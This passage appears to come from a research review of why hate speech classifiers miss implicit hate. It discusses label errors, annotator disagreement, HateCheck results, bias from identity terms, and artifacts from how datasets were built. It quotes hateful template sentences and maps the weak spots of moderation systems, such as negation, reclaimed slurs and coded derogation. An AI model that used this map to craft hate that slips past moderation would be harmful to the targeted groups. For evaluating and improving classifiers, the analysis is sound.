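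*ParsHate*'s gap would be hard to explain this way. Its developers picked half of the tweets at random. They chose the other half with a classifier, but took equal numbers from ten bands of predicted probability, from almost certainly harmless to almost certainly hateful. This procedure doesn't favour tweets that a classifier misses, yet *ParsHate* has the widest gap of all.

### What wrong labels do to a score

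Suppose a classifier is right about a share *a* of the messages in a two-label test, and a share *e* of the test labels is wrong. The classifier agrees with a label if both are right or if both are wrong. When the two kinds of error are independent, its measured accuracy is therefore

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.90 has a measured accuracy of 0.86 if 5 percent of the labels are wrong, and 0.74 if 20 percent are. If those were the label error rates for explicit and implicit messages, the test would show a 12-point gap even though the classifier was equally accurate on both. For comparison, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates an average label error rate of 3.3 percent or more across ten widely used test sets.

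Wrong labels also limit how high a classifier can score. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that even a perfect classifier can't be expected to score above the share of labels that are correct. ElSherief and colleagues' BERT had an accuracy of 78.3 percent on Latent Hatred, so under these assumptions no more than about 22 percent of the labels can be wrong. If 10 percent were wrong, BERT's true accuracy would be about 85 percent.

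The independence assumption, as Chen and colleagues formally state it, is that once the true class is known, the label doesn't depend on anything else about the message. This is doubtful for implicit hate speech, because annotators may also miss a coded reference that a classifier doesn't recognise. If both label the message harmless, the classifier is scored as correct. Such shared mistakes make a classifier look better than it is, so label errors can hide part of the gap as well as create it.

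For recall, the relevant errors are harmless messages that annotators labelled hateful. If these make up a share *f* of the messages labelled implicit hate speech, and the classifier's true recall is *r*, then

measured recall = *r*(1 − *f*) + *f* × false positive rate

Latent Hatred gives an idea of how large *f* can be. Research assistants rechecked the tweets labelled implicit and rejected 756 of them, or 15.4 percent, as not hateful. If those tweets had stayed in the test, a classifier with a true recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 5 percent would have had a measured recall of 0.68. The assistants checked only tweets labelled implicit, so they could not find implicit hate speech among the tweets labelled harmless.

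Some doubtful labels remained after the check. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) report finding what they call a substantial number of them while analysing their own classifier's errors. One tweet labelled hateful calls Berlin the new Jerusalem and says that more and more Israeli Jews are moving to Germany, but it seems only to link to a news article.

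Even so, label errors would have to be extremely common to explain the larger recall gaps by themselves. DeBERTa's recall on ISHate was 0.88 for explicit messages and 0.42 for implicit ones. Label errors alone could lower recall from 0.88 to 0.42 only if more than half of the implicit labels were wrong.

### How often annotators disagree

Nobody knows the true error rate of these labels, so researchers usually report how often annotators agree. In the first round of labelling for Latent Hatred, 45.6 percent of the tweets got a unanimous label and 49.7 percent a two-to-one vote. It follows that an average worker agreed with the majority label about 83 percent of the time, not much more often than BERT did in the later test. (The comparison is loose, because the workers had three labels to choose from and their own votes helped to make the majority.)

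The research assistants who sorted the implicit tweets into six classes had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 after training and 0.55 in a check halfway through. Crowd workers had agreed less than 30 percent of the time on the same task.

AbuseEval's initial kappa was 0.61 for three annotators labelling 100 tweets. Two of them agreed on 88 tweets, while the third agreed with one of them on only 67 and with the other on 70. Most of the disagreement therefore came from one person, who may simply have drawn the line in a different place.

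ISHate's annotators agreed more closely, with a Cohen's kappa (the equivalent for two annotators) of 0.793. But this figure measures agreement on whether a message is explicit or implicit, so it is weak evidence that they would have agreed on whether it was hateful. They spent about 30 seconds on an explicit message and around 80 to 90 on an implicit or subtle one. Crowd workers paid by the item have little reason to take that long.

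Agreement figures from different datasets are hard to compare. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful AI-generated images, two annotators gave the same label to 96 percent of the images, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.562. When hardly any images are hateful, two people who almost always answer "not hateful" will agree most of the time by chance. Explicit props such as a noose rarely caused disagreement.

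Comparing annotator agreement across tasks is more informative within one project. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), three annotators relabelled datasets for three tasks. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.71 for sentiment towards a topic, 0.68 for stance and 0.52 for hate speech. The paper attributes the difference to the fuzzy boundaries of hate speech.

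*ParsHate* compares explicit and implicit hate speech directly. Annotator agreement (kappa) was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful but 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit. Agreement on which words were hateful was 0.64 for explicit tweets and 0.44 for implicit ones. About 6 percent of explicit tweets and 16 percent of implicit tweets needed discussion because a majority vote did not settle the label. Even if all of those discussions had ended in the wrong label, the formula above would lower a true accuracy of 0.90 only to 0.85 for explicit tweets and 0.77 for implicit ones. That 8-point difference is a small part of the gap that the Llama 3 model showed.

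### Whose judgement the labels reflect

Annotators' beliefs affect what they label as hateful. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to fill in questionnaires about their attitudes and to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts, such as "Where is white history month?", were anti-Black but contained no slurs or swearwords.

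The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found these posts (r = −0.57). Statistically, this scale accounts for about a third of the variation between participants. People who believed that hate speech does harm gave higher ratings (r = 0.53), and people who thought offensive speech should be unrestricted gave lower ones (r = −0.47). The participants' race mattered less. On a five-point scale, Black participants gave the posts an average of 3.85 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59.

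Five other posts contained swearwords but no hostility towards a group. People's beliefs correlated less strongly with how offensive they found these posts, and the strongest correlation was with traditional values (r = 0.25). The experiment doesn't show that labels for implicit hate speech depend more on the annotator than labels for explicit hate speech do, because harmless swearing isn't explicit hate speech and this part of the study left out slurs on purpose.

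In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. This time the anti-Black posts could contain slurs. The associations were in the same direction. Sap and colleagues then compared these ratings with the scores of Google's Perspective API. On anti-Black posts, the API's scores correlated more closely with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and neither correlation is strong. If the difference is real, the same classifier would appear to miss less implicit hate speech when people who score high on racist beliefs label the test than when people who score low do.

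Sap and colleagues conclude that a majority vote is an inadequate label and suggest that classifiers should instead predict the distribution of opinions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) makes a similar argument about HateXplain, a dataset with the labels "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". Annotators disagreed on 48.7 percent of its 15,383 training posts. Among the 950 test posts with disagreement, 405 had votes only for "hate speech" and "offensive". The annotators of those posts all saw something objectionable but disagreed about how serious it was, a difference in values that even extensive annotator training might not remove.

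*ParsHate* treated disagreement between annotators as error. It gave them detailed rules, used agreement as a measure of quality and settled the remaining cases by discussion. This makes sense when some annotators missed a cultural or historical reference, such as an allusion to an execution, because they lacked information rather than held a different opinion. But the annotators also disagreed about whether sarcastic tweets were hateful or merely critical. In those cases, a vote or a discussion replaces a real difference of opinion with a single label.

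Agreement between AbuseEval's three annotators rose from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.86 after a discussion. They may have corrected their mistakes or given way to one another. All three were co-authors of the paper and had an interest in agreeing.

Testing classifiers only on messages that every annotator labelled the same way would remove the effect of such disputes on the gap. If recall were still much lower on implicit messages, disputed labels could not be the reason. Such a test would probably understate the gap, though, because it would also leave out many of the implicit messages that are hardest to understand.

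## Do classifiers decide by the presence of slurs and group names?

Scoring and labelling leave much of the accuracy gap between explicit and implicit hate speech unexplained. A common explanation for the rest is that classifiers react more to slurs, swearwords and group names than to what a sentence means. Caselli and colleagues ran a program that only looks for words on their list of 861 offensive words on the 860 test tweets from the OffensEval competition, and it came fairly close to the best classifier.

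| System | Macro-F1 | Precision on offensive tweets | Recall on offensive tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT (competition winner) | 0.828 | 0.758 | 0.745 |
| List of 563 words | 0.735 | 0.673 | 0.533 |
| List of 861 words | 0.722 | 0.629 | 0.558 |
| Support vector machine (organisers' baseline) | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.430 |

A team called Duluth had entered the shorter list in the competition. That list combined blacklists from the internet with words that occurred at least five times in offensive or hateful training messages. Both lists beat the organisers' support vector machine.

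The OffensEval test set explains much of this, because 154 of its 240 offensive tweets contain a profanity or slur. A high score on it therefore doesn't show whether a classifier interprets whole sentences or has only learned which words are rude.

The winning BERT did more than detect profanity and slurs, though. Its recall implies that it caught about 179 offensive tweets. Only 154 contain profanity or a slur, so it must have caught at least 25 of the 86 implicit ones. It also wrongly flagged fewer tweets than the 861-word list did (57 against 79). But it may have caught the implicit tweets because of other words, such as the names of politicians or groups.

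The gap between explicit and implicit detection doesn't show whether classifiers decide by the presence of slurs and group names. A person who read every sentence correctly but didn't know a certain stereotype or historical allusion would also miss more implicit than explicit hate speech. A better test changes a sentence's meaning while keeping a particular word, or changes the words while keeping roughly the same meaning. If a word's presence shifts the decision whatever the sentence means, that word is a lexical cue. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives a simple pair of sentences that share the word "hate". A classifier should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza".

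### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains thousands of short English sentences written for such tests. Röttger and colleagues started with 59 abilities that a classifier ought to have, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They kept 29 and wrote a separate set of sentences for each. Eighteen sets are hateful and 11 are harmless. The harmless sentences stay as close as possible to hateful ones, so "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants" in a single word. They left out anything that depends on a conversation, and also humour, because there was no consensus on when a joke is hateful.

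Röttger and colleagues made most of the sentences from templates such as "I hate [group]", which they filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each sentence. The researchers removed 173 sentences because of disagreements, which left 3,728. Agreement was almost perfect (kappa 0.93), so label errors can hardly have affected the results.

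They tested two BERT models and two commercial services, Google's Perspective (using its score for identity attacks) and Two Hat's SiftNinja. They fine-tuned one BERT model on the Davidson dataset, the 24,783 tweets that HateSonar's developers published in 2017, and the other on the Founta dataset of 99,996 tweets. They treated tweets labelled as merely offensive as not hateful. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each system flagged as hateful, converted from some of the published accuracies.

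| Sentences | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful** | | | | |
| Open dehumanisation ("[group] are scum") | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Implicit derogation ("[group] belong in a zoo") | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Hate with a slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Hate with profanity | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| **Harmless** | | | | |
| Reclaimed slurs | 60.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
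| Harmless profanity | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Denial of hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
| Neutral statement ("I live with two [group]") | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Positive statement ("I love [group]") | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 0.0 |

The two BERT models and Perspective flagged 14 to 20 percentage points fewer implicit derogations than open dehumanisations, but they still flagged most of the implicit ones. For the BERT trained on the Davidson dataset, this is little evidence that it recognises implicit hate, because it flagged neutral statements about the same groups even more often and may have reacted to the group's name alone. Perspective flagged 85 percent of the implicit derogations but only 16 percent of the neutral statements, so it must have used something besides the name.

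Denials of hate are the clearest failure. Perspective flagged more sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" than sentences saying that a group belongs in a zoo. The group name and a word such as "die" apparently outweighed the "no". But Perspective flagged 96.4 percent of sentences like "[group] lives do not matter", which are hateful only because of the negation. It may have learned that phrase as a whole, since it handled negation badly elsewhere.

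Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the insulted group use in a friendly or proud way. All four systems flagged sentences with reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful sentences with slurs. The decision depended heavily on which slur was used. The Davidson BERT wrongly flagged 2 of 34 sentences with two of the five reclaimed slurs and all 47 with the other three, so it seems to have decided largely by the word. But both BERT models and Perspective caught fewer hateful sentences with slurs than implicit derogations, so they seem to have reacted to particular slurs and hardly to others.

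For profanity, by contrast, the BERT models and Perspective labelled nearly all harmless swearing as non-hateful and still caught most hateful sentences with swearwords. Röttger and colleagues conclude that these systems can tell different uses of some swearwords apart. But the hateful sentences also name a group, while their examples of harmless swearing ("I wish someone could get me … out of here") don't. A classifier that flagged any sentence with both a swearword and a group name could pass both tests.

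SiftNinja behaves most like a plain slur list. It detected 9 percent of all hateful sentences but half of those with a slur, and it also flagged most uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful.

HateCheck also has 421 sentence templates, each filled in with the names of seven groups. The Davidson BERT classified 35 percent of the resulting sentences correctly when they were about women and 69 to 74 percent when they were about any other group. The Founta BERT did worst on disabled people, at 37 percent. Perspective classified about 80 percent correctly for every group. The two BERT models have the same architecture, so the difference in which groups they do worst on must come largely from their training data.

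Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. The test sentences are also simple, averaging fewer than nine words. Jin, Wanner and Shvets object in *GPT-HateCheck* that these sentences are often generic and unlike real messages, and they had language models write more varied ones.

### Later versions of the test

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the test to ten languages. It drops the cases for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Those were two of the best tests of whether a classifier decides by the presence of a slur.

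Kim (2025), in *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, relabelled HateCheck with three classes: hateful, offensive and clean. Kim then fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, five times on the Davidson dataset and averaged the results. The share of hateful sentences that RoBERTa labelled clean depended strongly on their vocabulary:

| Hateful sentences | Labelled clean |
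|---|---|
| With profanity | 3% |
| With a slur | 25% |
| Open dehumanisation | 49% |
| Implicit derogation | 63% |

RoBERTa labelled only 57 percent of neutral statements about groups as clean, slightly less than the share of implicitly derogatory statements it labelled clean. On average, then, it showed no ability to tell the two apart. It also labelled only 4 percent of harmless sentences with slur lookalikes as clean, though there were just 30 of these. By contrast, it labelled 95 percent of harmless complaints about objects, such as "I hate pizza", as clean.

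These figures are rough because accuracy on a single set of sentences often varied by 10 to 20 points between runs. The 3 percent for profanity also overstates RoBERTa's failure, because the model labelled most of those sentences offensive rather than hateful, and Kim's scheme counts swearing as offensive whether or not it is hateful.

### The same errors in real messages

In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) looked for two kinds of classifier error in real tweets: missing abuse that contains no keyword, and flagging harmless tweets that contain one. Their keywords were 1,532 slurs and 298 swearwords from two public lists. They fine-tuned BERT on three datasets, AbuseEval, Davidson and Founta, after converting the labels to "abuse" (which includes hate speech), "offensive" and "normal".

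On every dataset, BERT tended to label abusive and offensive tweets without keywords as normal. It also tended to label normal tweets with a keyword as offensive. It was much more likely to pass an abusive tweet without keywords as normal than to flag a normal tweet that contained one. A pure keyword matcher would have made both errors every time, so BERT must have used more than keywords, particularly on normal tweets.

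The false flags depended on the dataset. In Davidson, 3,992 of the 4,163 normal tweets contain a keyword, and BERT recognised normal tweets about equally well with and without one. False flags were most frequent on Founta, where only 5,517 of 67,881 normal tweets contain a keyword and the link between keywords and labels is strongest. BERT can evidently learn that a keyword is harmless in some tweets if it sees enough of them in training. (How collecting and labelling the tweets creates such links is a subject of its own.)

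The misses are harder to interpret, partly because the Davidson dataset has only 22 abusive tweets without a keyword, too few to learn from or to test on. Yin and Zubiaga also define implicit abuse by the absence of listed words, so some of it may be literal. When they tested each BERT model on the other two datasets, implicit abuse was again among the hardest material to classify.

### Names of groups

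An identity term is a neutral name for a social group, such as "Muslims" or "women". Engineers at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, noticed early that these terms could cause a classifier to flag a comment. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. People had labelled each comment by whether it was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The network gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

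This happens because some group names are overrepresented in the toxic training comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) found that 57.4 percent of the 868 comments containing the word in the published dataset were toxic. The imbalance was much smaller for other terms, such as "black", which appeared in 0.7 percent of toxic comments and 0.6 percent of all comments.

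Dixon and colleagues measured the problem with 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything." For each term, they calculated how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up the differences. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen so that comments with an affected term were toxic no more often than other comments of the same length.

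The summed differences fell by 29 percent. Adding the same number of random passages increased them by 5 percent, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more data. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, went from 0.960 to 0.959. The network had therefore relied on identity terms more than it needed to.

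Swapping names in a single sentence shows more directly that they affect a classifier's rating. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe toxicity classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless. Singers' names also changed the score in an example from *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), where "I hate Justin Timberlake" got a toxicity score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" got 0.69.

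Group names are less obviously related to the explicit–implicit gap than slurs are. Much implicit hate speech names its target, so a classifier that overreacts to group names can flag it without recognizing the implied meaning. This can make the gap look smaller than it would if detection depended on meaning, but it also causes false alarms and doesn't help with messages that leave the group unnamed.

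### Measuring and penalising a word's contribution

Researchers can also estimate how much a single word adds to a decision. The simplest method is to blank out the word and see how far the score drops. Suppose a classifier gives hateful messages positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. If "Some people are gay" scores 1.5, and the same sentence with "gay" blanked out scores −0.5, the word contributed 2.0.

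A large contribution isn't always a fault. Without "Muslims", the sentence "Muslims terrorize the world daily" is no longer hate speech, so a classifier that understood it perfectly would also give the name a large contribution. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, therefore used a method called Sampling and Occlusion, which also varies the words around the one in question. A language model repeatedly replaces the neighbouring words with other plausible ones, while the rest of the message stays the same. The contribution of a word or phrase *p* in a message *x* is then the average drop in the score:

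φ(*p*) = E[*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *p*)]

Here *s* is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate", and E is the average over the sampled neighbours. If φ stays high whatever the neighbours are, the word pushes the decision towards "hate" largely by itself.

Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. The 20 words that contributed most, on average, to the model's hate predictions included slurs, but also "mosques", "Jews", "Islam" and "Muslim". They also included "nitrous", presumably because BERT splits rare words into fragments and this one starts with the same letters as a slur.

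They then penalised these contributions during training. Ordinary training minimises a classification loss, *L*′, which is large when the classifier gets its training messages wrong. Kennedy and colleagues added a second term:

*L* = *L*′ + α Σ φ(*w*)²

The sum runs over the words *w* in a message that are on a list of 25 group names and related terms, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier can still use a name together with the words around it, but it is penalised when the name alone affects its output. For comparison, the researchers trained a version with the 25 words deleted from all messages. They tested every version on 1,586 other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the listed words, which they assumed to be free of hate speech.

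| Version of BERT | Precision (Gab) | Recall (Gab) | F1 (Gab) | News articles correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Listed words deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The stronger penalty cut the share of news articles that BERT wrongly flagged from 22 to 10 percent. Recall on hate speech rose slightly, but well within the variation between the ten training runs, and precision on Gab fell by more than five points. The weaker penalty didn't hurt performance on Gab but removed only a quarter of the false alarms.

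Deleting the names reduced false alarms about as much as the stronger penalty did, but recall fell by almost seven points. On Gab, at least, group names are useful evidence when the classifier uses them in context. The second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, doesn't confirm this. Recall there was slightly higher without the names (57.0) than with them (54.4).

Under the penalty, "Muslim" dropped 1,855 places in the ranking of words by contribution, while "infection" rose 2,556 and "poisoned" rose 357. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT had learned more from the context of the names. Another possible explanation is that one set of lexical cues partly replaced another, since "infection" can also occur in a harmless post about a hospital. They didn't report recall separately for implicit hate speech. They admit that their classifiers still can't reason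 across sentences, for example when a post recounts an insult to several countries and then adds that the speaker was only telling the truth.

### Commercial moderation services

Website operators often rent a classifier instead of training one. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They could see only the inputs and the output scores. The table compares two of their four datasets of human-written or machine-written messages. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) consists mainly of real posts with implicit hate speech and stereotypes. Civil Comments is a collection of longer comments that Hartmann and colleagues class as explicit.

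| Service | SBIC (implicit): hate missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | Civil Comments (explicit): hate missed | Civil Comments: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 25.1% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Google Natural Language | 22.4% | 50.3% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 42.0% | 32.0% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 53.4% | 9.0% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| Perspective | 55.0% | 21.8% | 20.9% | 3.3% |

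Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perspective all missed more of the implicit hate speech than of the explicit. A stricter threshold for flagging can't explain this for Amazon, Microsoft and Perspective, because they also flagged more harmless messages on SBIC. It could be part of the reason for OpenAI. Google had low miss rates, but it flagged about half of the harmless messages. The two datasets differ in message length, source and labelling, so the gaps in miss rates don't measure the effect of implicitness alone. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-generated implicit messages, Perspective missed 75.4 percent of the hateful messages and flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless ones.

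Hartmann and colleagues tested whether group names were responsible by swapping them in about 35,000 pairs of sentences and comparing the scores. Most names of minorities raised the score relative to the matching majority term. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people, and it averaged 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 for "gay" and related words. But terms for Latin American people often got lower scores than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

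They also estimated the contributions of individual words with SHAP, a method that blanks out words in many combinations and averages the effect of each. Identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jews" were among the strongest contributors to false alarms. In missed hateful messages, friendly words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score. Pleasant words may therefore also decide the outcome, by making a hostile message look harmless.

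Two of the researchers then read a sample of 1,086 misses and 928 false alarms alongside the word contributions and sorted the errors by cause. They attributed 19 to 28 percent of each service's misses to implicit hate, 8 to 15 percent to an unfamiliar or indirect name for the target, and 4 to 9 percent to positive words. They didn't think another 7 to 12 percent were hateful. Neutral sentences with an identity term made up 15 to 27 percent of the false alarms for four services, but only 6 percent for Perspective.

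Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely heavily on identity terms and therefore miss implicit hate speech that lacks them. The name swaps are good evidence of the reliance, but it is less certain that this reliance causes the misses, because they calculated word contributions only for errors. Identity terms may contribute just as much to correct decisions, and a missed message without an identity term may simply be difficult to classify.

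### Slurs as evidence

However, slurs and swearwords arguably do indicate hostility, so a sensible classifier should use them. By Yin and Zubiaga's counts, 72 percent of the tweets with a keyword in AbuseEval are abusive or offensive, compared with 26 percent of those without one. In Founta, the figures are 83 and 8 percent.

If a classifier could detect only whether an AbuseEval tweet contains a keyword, its most accurate strategy would be to flag every tweet with a keyword and no others. It would be right 73 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a program that never flagged anything, but it would miss every abusive tweet without a keyword. A classifier can therefore miss all implicit abuse even when it uses weak evidence correctly.

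However, the right weight for a keyword depends on how common offensive language is where the classifier is used. Yin and Zubiaga note that offensive language generally makes up less than 3 percent of social media content, far less than in any of these datasets. In AbuseEval, a keyword is about five times as common in abusive or offensive tweets as in normal ones. If that ratio also held on a platform where 3 percent of messages are offensive, only about 14 percent of messages with a keyword would be offensive. A classifier that had learned to expect 72 percent of them to be offensive would wrongly flag far too many messages.

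Most sentences that contain both "Muslim" and "die" may well be hostile, but "No Muslim deserves to die" isn't, and a reader can tell that from the sentence alone. Perspective misclassified 96 percent of such denials, which shows that it gives individual words too much weight. Some newer systems make similar errors. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven of them. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group.

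Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because whether a slur is friendly often depends on who is speaking to whom, which the text doesn't always show. Some false alarms are therefore reasonable when a classifier receives only the text. But HateCheck's annotators also had only the text, and they agreed almost perfectly that its reclaimed slurs were harmless.

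## What do the training data teach a classifier?

A fine-tuned classifier learns from its training messages how much weight to give a slur or a group name. If researchers found the hateful messages by searching for slurs, slurs will predict the label well. The word "football" may predict it just as well if the hateful messages came from an argument about women in sport.

### Why datasets aren't random samples

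A dataset built by labeling randomly chosen messages would contain very few abusive ones. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, put the share of abusive tweets between 0.1 and 3 percent, depending on the kind of abuse. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each one. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful, which is within the earlier range. Of the 20,000 tweets from Kenya, 31 were hateful. The figure for English was 0.4 percent, so researchers would have to label about 250,000 English tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones.

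Most researchers therefore look where they expect to find hate. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets. Developers searched for keywords or hashtags to build 73 of them, collected whatever people posted to certain pages, forums or accounts for 26, and collected the messages of certain users for 25. Many combined several methods.

Each collection method can leave an artifact in the dataset. A classifier trained on messages found by keyword search can learn the keywords. Messages from a few pages share those pages' topics, and messages from a few users reflect those users' writing styles and favourite subjects.

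The selection method also affects which harmless messages a dataset contains. All tweets in the Davidson dataset contain a term from a hate speech lexicon, so the training data include these terms in harmless tweets too. Founta and colleagues instead took about 70,000 tweets at random and added 10,000 that had a strongly negative tone and at least one word from two lists of offensive terms. In a sample with equal numbers of random and added tweets, almost half of the labels were "abusive" or "hateful", and nearly all of these were on added tweets. This probably explains why keywords predict the label so well in the Founta dataset, and why Yin and Zubiaga's BERT models wrongly flagged harmless tweets with a keyword most often on that dataset.

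### How much of the hate contains swearwords

ElSherief and colleagues counted how many of the hateful messages in several English datasets contain a swearword.

| Dataset | How the developers found the messages | Hateful messages with a swearword |
|---|---|---|
| Founta | Random tweets, plus tweets with offensive words | 73.9% |
| Davidson | Tweets with terms from a hate speech lexicon | 69.8% |
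| Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) | Compilation of several sources | 28.5% |
| Gab | Random sample of posts | 28.2% |
| Waseem | Tweets with terms linked to sexism and racism | 17.6% |
| Stormfront | Posts from a white supremacist forum | 7.8% |
| Latent Hatred | Hate groups' tweets, minus those with listed words | 3.2% |

The Waseem dataset also began with a keyword search, but its share of swearwords is only a quarter of Davidson's. *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) lists the 17 search terms. Most are topics or slogans, such as "victim card", "islam terrorism" and the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. How much swearing a keyword search collects evidently depends on the keywords.

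The Gab sample is the only purely random one in the table, so its 28.2 percent may be the best available estimate for hate speech that nobody has preselected, although it comes from one rather unusual network. Swearing is only a rough guide to explicitness, since "I hate immigrants" is explicit but contains no swearword.

### One classifier on six datasets

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined how the selection of messages affects classification scores. They took six datasets, reduced all labels to "abusive" and "not abusive", and ran FastText, a program that judges a message mainly by its words, on each. They trained it on nine tenths of a dataset and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every message had been tested. They counted an abusive message as explicit if it contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. The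 last column gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Source | Messages | Abusive | Selection | Explicit share of abuse | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia discussions | 312,737 | 9.6% | Random, then boosted | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | 59,357 | 14.1% | Random, then boosted | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Various | 1,525 | 31.9% | Random, then boosted | 64.7% | 83.3 |
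| Warner | Various | 3,438 | 14.3% | By topic or search term | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | 16,165 | 35.3% | By topic or search term | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 15,000 | 58.1% | By topic or search term | 32.7% | 70.4 |

"Boosted" means that the developers took a random sample and added messages likely to be abusive. The Kaggle dataset, for instance, includes extra comments by Wikipedia users who had been blocked for personal attacks.

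F1 is lower on datasets where a smaller share of the abuse is explicit, as expected if implicit abuse is harder to classify. The exception is the Waseem dataset. More than half of its abusive tweets contain no word from the lexicon, but FastText scored almost nine points higher on it than on Warner, which has a larger explicit share. Waseem was also by far the most widely used dataset in the field at the time.

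To find out why, Wiegand and colleagues looked for the words most strongly associated with abusive messages. They measured the association by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, abusive) = log₂ [P(word and abusive) / (P(word) × P(abusive))]

Suppose 350 of 1,000 tweets are abusive, and "football" appears in 20 tweets, 19 of them abusive. The word and the label occur together in 1.9 percent of tweets. If they were unrelated, the expected share would be 0.02 × 0.35, or 0.7 percent. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(0.019 / 0.007), or about 1.44. A word such as "today" that appears in 100 tweets, 35 of them abusive, has a PMI of log₂(0.035 / 0.035), which is 0. The highest possible value here is 1.51, which a word reaches if it appears only in abusive tweets, even if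 it occurs just once. A high PMI alone therefore doesn't make a word important.

In the Founta dataset, the ten words with the highest PMI are nearly all swearwords, slurs or insults such as "idiot". In Waseem, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", and the top ten also include "sport" and "driver". The dataset contains many tweets about whether women are fit to comment on football. Other datasets whose developers selected messages by topic have similar associations. "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the most predictive words in Warner, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In Kumar, ordinary Arabic first names are associated with abuse.

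### Football as a sign of abuse

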